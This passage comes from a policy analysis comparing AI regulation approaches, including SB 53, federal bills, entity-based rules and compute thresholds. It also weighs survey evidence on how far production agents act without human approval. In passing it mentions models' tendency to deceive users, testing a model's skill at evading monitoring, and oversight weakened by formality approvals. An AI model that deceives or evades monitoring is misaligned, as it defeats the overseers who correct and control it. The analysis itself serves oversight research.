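Neither law imposes any duty on a bank that runs a fraud scorer or uses a frontier model to sort complaints. SB 53 does cover some of the risk that surveys of users can't reveal, because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of frontier models.

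Congress has not yet passed an equivalent law, but by December 4, 2026 it had three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
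- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Developers would be liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months.

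### Regulating uses, models or companies

Supporters of regulating how AI is used say that this leaves developers free to experiment, while supporters of regulating models say that their approach puts the burden on a few developers and leaves everyone else free to use AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, rejects both as the main approach to regulating frontier AI.

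Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against relying on use rules partly because some dangers arise during training. A customer can't easily detect a model's tendency to deceive people, and may be the first to be deceived. Use rules can also be more burdensome than they look, because they apply to so many organisations. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required companies to write a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI system with a material effect on access to jobs, loans or other important services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a company might have needed both just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

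Rules about individual models have a different weakness, because danger can depend on everything else the developer does. For instance, a highly capable agent that lacks information about making biological weapons could get it from a much weaker model. A thief could also steal a training method without stealing any model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore want the law to cover companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on developing general AI. They compare this with banking, where one procedural failure can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs are easier to regulate one by one, because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They expect a company's spending to change more slowly than AI models do, so the law would need fewer updates. They estimate that between five and ten US companies are at the frontier. Their proposal excludes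 narrow systems such as insurance-claims software.

A spending rule fits the concentration view well, but only while dangerous abilities remain expensive. It would miss a small company that fine-tunes a capable open-weight model, and it would probably miss most developers of hazardous biology tools.

Wang and colleagues recommend the opposite default, that regulators target uses and their consequences. This is fairly easy for task-specific models. Hiring, credit and tenant-screening models raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, and an evaluator can compare their predictions with known outcomes. But a single general model may write children's stories, draft contracts and debug software. Those uses have little in common except technical facts about the model, such as its size, so rules for the model as a whole tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

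Rules tied to a technique also encourage evasion. After the EU restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. They obtained similar traits, with risks that may be as great or greater.

Wang and colleagues still allow technical rules as a last resort if regulating the use is impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the costs. They give catastrophic risk from general-purpose AI as an example and compare it with nuclear safety, where waiting for harm to appear would be too late. This puts them closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan on catastrophic risk than their general advice suggests. They would also look for other places to prevent the harm. For a biological attack, these include laboratories and suppliers of dangerous materials, which regulators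 can supervise whatever kind of model the attacker used.

### Why computing thresholds go out of date

Regulators like computing thresholds because developers can measure computation and estimate it before training. But computation is only a proxy for ability, which is a proxy for risk.

Training compute has become a weaker proxy for capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

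A single model above the compute threshold would make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law's reporting duties for new models and serious incidents apply to *frontier models*, so they might not cover a very capable model below the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

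Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ instead, which would cover more of its own models. Suppose, as an invented rate, that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. The ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after *t* years, where:

10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ = 10²⁵

*t* = ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

A tenfold cut in the threshold would therefore offset only about two years of progress. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering it, and each cut could cover more models that pose little danger, such as large climate models.

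It is also unclear what counts as training. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ to generate its training data with an older model, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. The new model exceeds California's threshold only if the operations used to generate the data are included. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. They add that a model often does better when it can use more computation to answer each question, which a threshold based on training computation doesn't measure. Such a threshold also doesn't cover a system of several hundred small models working together.

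Another technical measure may not solve the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring and the share of AI development it carries out.

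Tests of ability are more directly relevant to risk, but they are a poor way to decide which models a law covers. If the law applied only to models known to be dangerous, developers would have a reason not to investigate. A crude measure such as computation or spending can avoid this if it decides only who has to run the tests, and the results then decide which safeguards apply. The threshold can be low because a false alarm would lead to some extra testing, not a ban.

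### Standards written for narrow systems

Even a well-aimed law needs standards that explain how to comply. Ziosi and colleagues found in an Oxford-led review that existing standards mostly address narrow systems. Two international standards from 2023, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, are examples.

Risk management normally begins with a system's intended use, its users and its limits. The makers of a model that inspects welds can describe these in a page. The developer of a general model can't list every use, and a customer who fine-tunes it becomes partly a developer, which makes it harder to apply the roles that standards assign.

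The next step is to decide how much risk is acceptable. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier developers have no comparable figure. They mostly set capability thresholds, such as a certain level of skill at cyberattacks, and add safeguards when a model reaches one. Reaching a threshold shows that harm is possible, but not how likely it is.

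Many developers also judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, the extra risk compared with a baseline such as a competitor's latest model. If each new model were allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases could make the risk 2.6 times as large (1.1¹⁰), even though every model had passed its own test.

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards. Few of those standards suit their models, so for now the developers largely set their own.

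### What each view would change

Some rules make sense whichever of the four views is right. An unfair credit model, for example, harms people even if it could never cause a catastrophe, so the EU has reason to regulate it. The views differ over what else governments should do.

| If this view is right | Whom new rules should mainly bind | Most useful change |
|---|---|---|
| Services picture | Companies that combine services | Limit what an orchestrator may do, and record what passes between services |
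| Concentration view | Developers of the most capable models | Test models before internal use, and stop relying on 10²⁶ operations |
| Slow diffusion | Deployers and industry regulators | Strengthen approval, liability and incident reporting in each industry |
| Dangerous interactions | Groups of connected systems and their shared suppliers | Test systems together, and give regulators the power to pause them |

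If advanced AI takes the form of many separate services, the EU's rule about repurposed systems would be a good starting point for regulation, since it places duties on the company that decides what a system is for. Lawmakers could extend it to a company that connects many harmless services to one orchestrator.

If the concentration view is right, the EU's delay in regulating high-risk uses hardly affects catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would matter far more, because the most dangerous model may have no customers. An 18-month wait for those tests would then be a serious flaw.

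Slow diffusion would make both delays less harmful, since hospitals and banks would still be adopting AI gradually when the rules took effect. But Narayanan's concern about a fully closed loop of AI research would remain. Of the three federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act addresses that concern most directly.

Dangerous interactions between AI systems would require the biggest change to these laws, because they mostly assess one system, model or developer at a time. Two petrol stations' pricing programs could each pass an inspection and still keep prices high together. A regulator would need to know which companies buy from the same supplier and which programs react to each other.

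## Which deployment facts would change a safety conclusion

A government choosing between these rules would want to know which view is right. Most of the figures it could easily look up, such as how many banks use fraud models, would hardly help, because every side expected them. Other facts would help much more but are harder to collect.

### How far a fact should move an undecided person

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that narrow models are 90% likely to stay in use if the services picture is right and 85% likely if the concentration view is right. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06. Someone who is undecided starts with odds of 1 to 1 and multiplies them by the ratio, so the probability of the services picture becomes:

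1.06 ÷ (1.06 + 1) ≈ 51%

Suppose that in 2029 agents can reliably carry out hundreds of steps, but most companies still make them stop for approval after ten. Supporters of the services picture might have thought this 60% likely, since they expect people to want bounded roles for agents. Supporters of the concentration view mostly expect competition to remove such checks, so they might have said 15%. The outcome is then four times as likely under the services picture, so someone who began with even odds between the two views would now give the services picture a probability of 80%.

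| Possible fact | Likely if services picture is right | Likely if concentration view is right | Even odds become, if true | Even odds become, if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow models stay in use | 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |
| Reliable agents still stop after ten steps | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |

Matching one fact of the second kind would take about 24 independent facts of the first. Surveys of banks, insurers and factories would not count as independent, because the same low running costs explain why all of them keep narrow models.

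A likelihood ratio compares only two views at a time. Someone who expects slow diffusion would also expect companies to be cautious in 2029, so the second fact would be weak evidence for choosing between that view and the services picture. A person can also hold more than one of the four views, for instance that diffusion is slow and that interacting systems are dangerous.

### Seven facts about AI in use

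| Fact | Services picture | Concentration view | Slow diffusion | Dangerous interactions | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of narrow models | Large | Large or small | Large for years | Large, but harmful only where models affect each other or fail together | Fair for firms and uses, poor for models |
| Share of new systems that are general | Large or small, with bounded roles | Large or small | Rises slowly in high-stakes work | Large or small | Fair in a few sectors |
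| How long production agents act without approval | Briefly, even once reliable | Longer as they improve | Briefly now, longer over decades | Long enough to react to each other before people can step in | Fair but incomplete |
| Whether general agents can command critical narrow systems | Only within fixed limits | Increasingly | Rarely for many years | Sometimes, though harm doesn't require it | Poor |
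| Capability gap between internal and public models | Small, because progress spreads across an industry | Sometimes large | Possibly large, with little effect before deployment | No clear prediction | Poor |
| How many narrow models share an ancestor or supplier | Some, with many competing suppliers | Many, because few companies build the best models | Changes slowly | Many | Fair in UK finance, poor elsewhere |
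| Whether bounded systems match agents on long tasks | Yes, on most tasks | No, on the most dangerous tasks | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Almost none |

The first two facts are among the easiest to measure, but they barely help distinguish between the four views. For example, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that foundation models made up 17% of AI uses among UK financial firms. This is a helpful baseline, but supporters of all four views could accept it.

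Data on shared suppliers are more informative. In the same 2024 survey, three companies made up 44% of the model suppliers that firms reported (law firm Lewis Silkin, 2024). By 2026, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth (凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). These figures support the worry about failures with a common cause, but they don't show how many narrow models descend from the same base model, since two banks can buy unrelated models from one supplier.

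The data are worst for the facts that would best distinguish the services picture from the concentration view. Outsiders know about internal models mainly from company disclosures and leaks. The tool study described earlier counted the tools developers had published for agents, not what hospitals or grid operators let agents control. To get data for the last row, researchers would need to give a team of bounded systems and a single general agent the same month-long projects and budget. How long agents act without approval distinguishes the views fairly well, and several groups have begun to measure it.

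### Ten steps at a time

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover the 86 systems that were in production or in pilots. Of the 60 systems with data on steps, 68% took at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Research prototypes took considerably more, so teams seem to tighten the limit on steps when they deploy.

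In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers had also fixed the order of the work in advance. An agent that handles insurance claims, for instance, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step, but it can't add a step or choose a different objective. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates software failures and proposes a repair, which engineers then carry out. Only one team let an agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

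With 60 systems, the 68% figure has a sampling uncertainty of about 12 percentage points either way. The sample also isn't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through conferences and professional networks. Steps differ a lot in importance, since reading a document and sending a payment could each count as one.

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on reducing risks in agent products. Many had reduced the risks by making the product less agentic.

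| What developers limited | Developers who described this | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 15 of 35 | Replacing free choice of steps with a predefined workflow |
| Tools and environment | 8 of 35 | Providing only tools with a specific purpose |
| Autonomy | 7 of 35 | Asking the user to confirm before deleting a policy |
| Goals | 5 of 35 | Assigning easier problems |

Twelve of the developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and maintaining the agent's performance, and one said that an agent becomes less valuable as its developers restrict its tools. Seventeen worried that their controls worked inconsistently, often because the controls themselves relied on language models. Since all 35 developers worked at one company and had experience of addressing risk, the study is better evidence of why developers limit agents than of how common each limit is.

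Newer surveys of users mostly find that people supervise their agents. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 63% of 1,100 respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Yet the share using agents at work had risen from 31% to 59% since the previous year's survey. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) covered about 100 firms. The Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网) reports that 80% of them had deployed agents but only 2% gave agents high autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year.

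Senior leaders describe agents as having more freedom than programmers do. In a survey of 1,754 leaders, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material decisions (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026). In another survey, over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own (Pogorelec, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026). Both groups' accounts could be accurate, because a leader can truthfully say yes if the organisation has one such agent, while a programmer asked about usual practice describes the typical one. The exceptional agent matters more for catastrophic risk, though leaders may not know exactly what their agents can do.

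### Do general models in bounded jobs count as services?

Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied use general models that people have restricted to particular jobs, like the complaints desk described at the beginning. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models, mostly frontier ones, and 14 used off-the-shelf models without further training.

These deployments fit Drexler's description of AI as services, especially his 2023 revision, in which general models take on specialised roles. They also partly support his advice. Among practitioners who had compared their agent with other ways of doing the job, 83% preferred the agent, so a company can apparently get useful work from an agent while people approve the important steps.

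These deployment facts are weaker evidence that the services picture will hold for more capable AI. Agents made a lot of mistakes in 2025, so even people who expected powerful autonomous agents later would have expected companies to supervise the 2025 agents closely. What companies do as agents improve is a better test. Agents have improved a great deal since, as their scores on the Remote Labor Index show. If companies had limited agents only because the agents were unreliable, those limits should be considerably looser by now.

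UK financial firms apparently have not removed the limits on their AI agents. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that autonomous trading remained limited in October 2026. This is modest evidence against the idea that companies remove the limits as soon as agents improve, but it comes from a cautious and heavily regulated industry. It also fits slow diffusion as well as it fits the services picture, because a bank waiting for its lawyers to approve more autonomy looks the same as one that has decided supervised agents are better. Evidence from start-ups and individual programmers would reveal more about what people prefer, because they have fewer procedures to change.

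### Who can lift the limits

A general model restricted to a narrow job keeps its other abilities, so how much safety the restrictions provide depends on what it would take to remove them.

Some of the limits are technical. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes the caution that Pan and colleagues found to current models' unreliability. If that is the whole explanation, the limits will weaken as models improve, even if what companies want doesn't change.

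Other limits are settings, which developers can change without building a new system. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent system for scientific computing in which a person must approve every workflow that the agent submits. The system's developers would let the agent do more alone if they had evidence that it could act reliably without correction. Limits on access are harder to change than settings but don't require a new system, since engineers may have to connect the agent to a new database or payment system before it can use one.

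People readily change the settings of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. But they had moved from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something went wrong, which gives less protection when an action can't be undone.

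The 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Better models don't fully explain this growth, because it was smooth, and model improvements alone would have produced jumps at each release. Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic sells the product, and a long turn doesn't prove that the work was good, but users' choices clearly account for part of the limit on autonomy.

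Oversight can also weaken without any change of setting. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve everything as a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its stated level. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit proposals. Testers can also insert a serious mistake, see whether the reviewer notices, and block the action before it does harm.

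Companies sometimes tighten limits too. VentureBeat asked organisations with autonomous agents whether they let automated tests alone approve some changes to live systems, or planned to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share answering yes fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Differences between the two groups of respondents may explain part of this rapid fall, but a company can reverse a decision about approvals much faster than it can replace its software.

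Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice. Many jobs have no quick, automatic check. An insurance agent's mistake, for example, may go unnoticed until someone loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed. In coding, tests provide such a check. If this difference decides where limits last, people may keep them in insurance and drop them in software development. The remaining limits would then be less reassuring, because coding agents are the ones most useful for speeding up AI research.

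### Counting models instead of weighing their powers

Suppose a company runs 199 narrow models and one general agent that can retrain, reconfigure or switch off all the others. The share of its models that are narrow, 99.5%, is a very poor measure of the company's safety because it leaves out the agent's control over the rest. It would be more useful to list what each system can change, who can stop it and how quickly. Such a list would show, for example, that a fraud scorer can block payments and that the agent can alter the fraud scorer and every other model.

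Averages over agents can mislead in the same way. Pan and colleagues' 68% figure gives equal weight to an agent with a few hundred users and one with a million. The other 32% could include the agents with the most access, but the published figures don't show whether they do.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions. Most were probably harmless, since sending an email counts as irreversible, and some may have been part of tests. But to judge the danger, we would have to look at the worst of the 8,000, and the other 99.2% would not help with that.

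### Reading the current stock as a trend

A survey of AI systems in use mostly reflects past decisions about what to install. Agents' permissions can change much faster than the installed systems do, but an average across agents can hide the change.

Claude Code's median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, even as the longest turns nearly doubled. Many new users were joining, and new users tend to be cautious. An illustrative calculation shows the effect. Suppose that new users turn on automatic approval in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%, and that each group accounts for half of all sessions. The average is:

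0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%

If the product then becomes popular and new users account for 80% of sessions, the average falls to:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%

Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that people were becoming more careful, although every user was becoming more permissive with experience. To find the trend, researchers should follow the same users or companies over time and report the longest runs as well as the typical one. They also need more than a few months of data, because Anthropic's longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January and VentureBeat's figure fell by 19 points in a month.

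### Treating public deployment as all deployment

The evidence on production agents comes mainly from companies that use AI in their products and from customers of AI developers. It largely leaves out internal deployment, where the most capable agents may have the most access. Published usage data are also incomplete. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and each instruction led to around ten actions by the agent, though sometimes to more than 100. The study excludes the substantial share of activity in which nobody is exchanging messages with the agent, where we would expect the most autonomous use.

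Such gaps weaken evidence that would otherwise be strong. Return to the illustrative fact about reliable agents that still stop after ten steps, which was 60% likely on the services picture and 15% likely on the concentration view. Suppose that a survey always detects short runs when they are the norm. When long runs are the norm, it still reports short ones half the time, because it misses internal and unattended agents. The chance that it reports short runs is then:

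Services picture: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80

Concentration view: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575

The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.4, so the evidence raises a 50% probability to 58% instead of 80%. To fix this, researchers would need records from the developers themselves rather than a larger survey of the same kind of company. The records would have to show how long the developers' internal agents run, what the agents can change and how often a person stops them. The risk summaries that large developers must send to California under SB 53 don't have to include any of this information.
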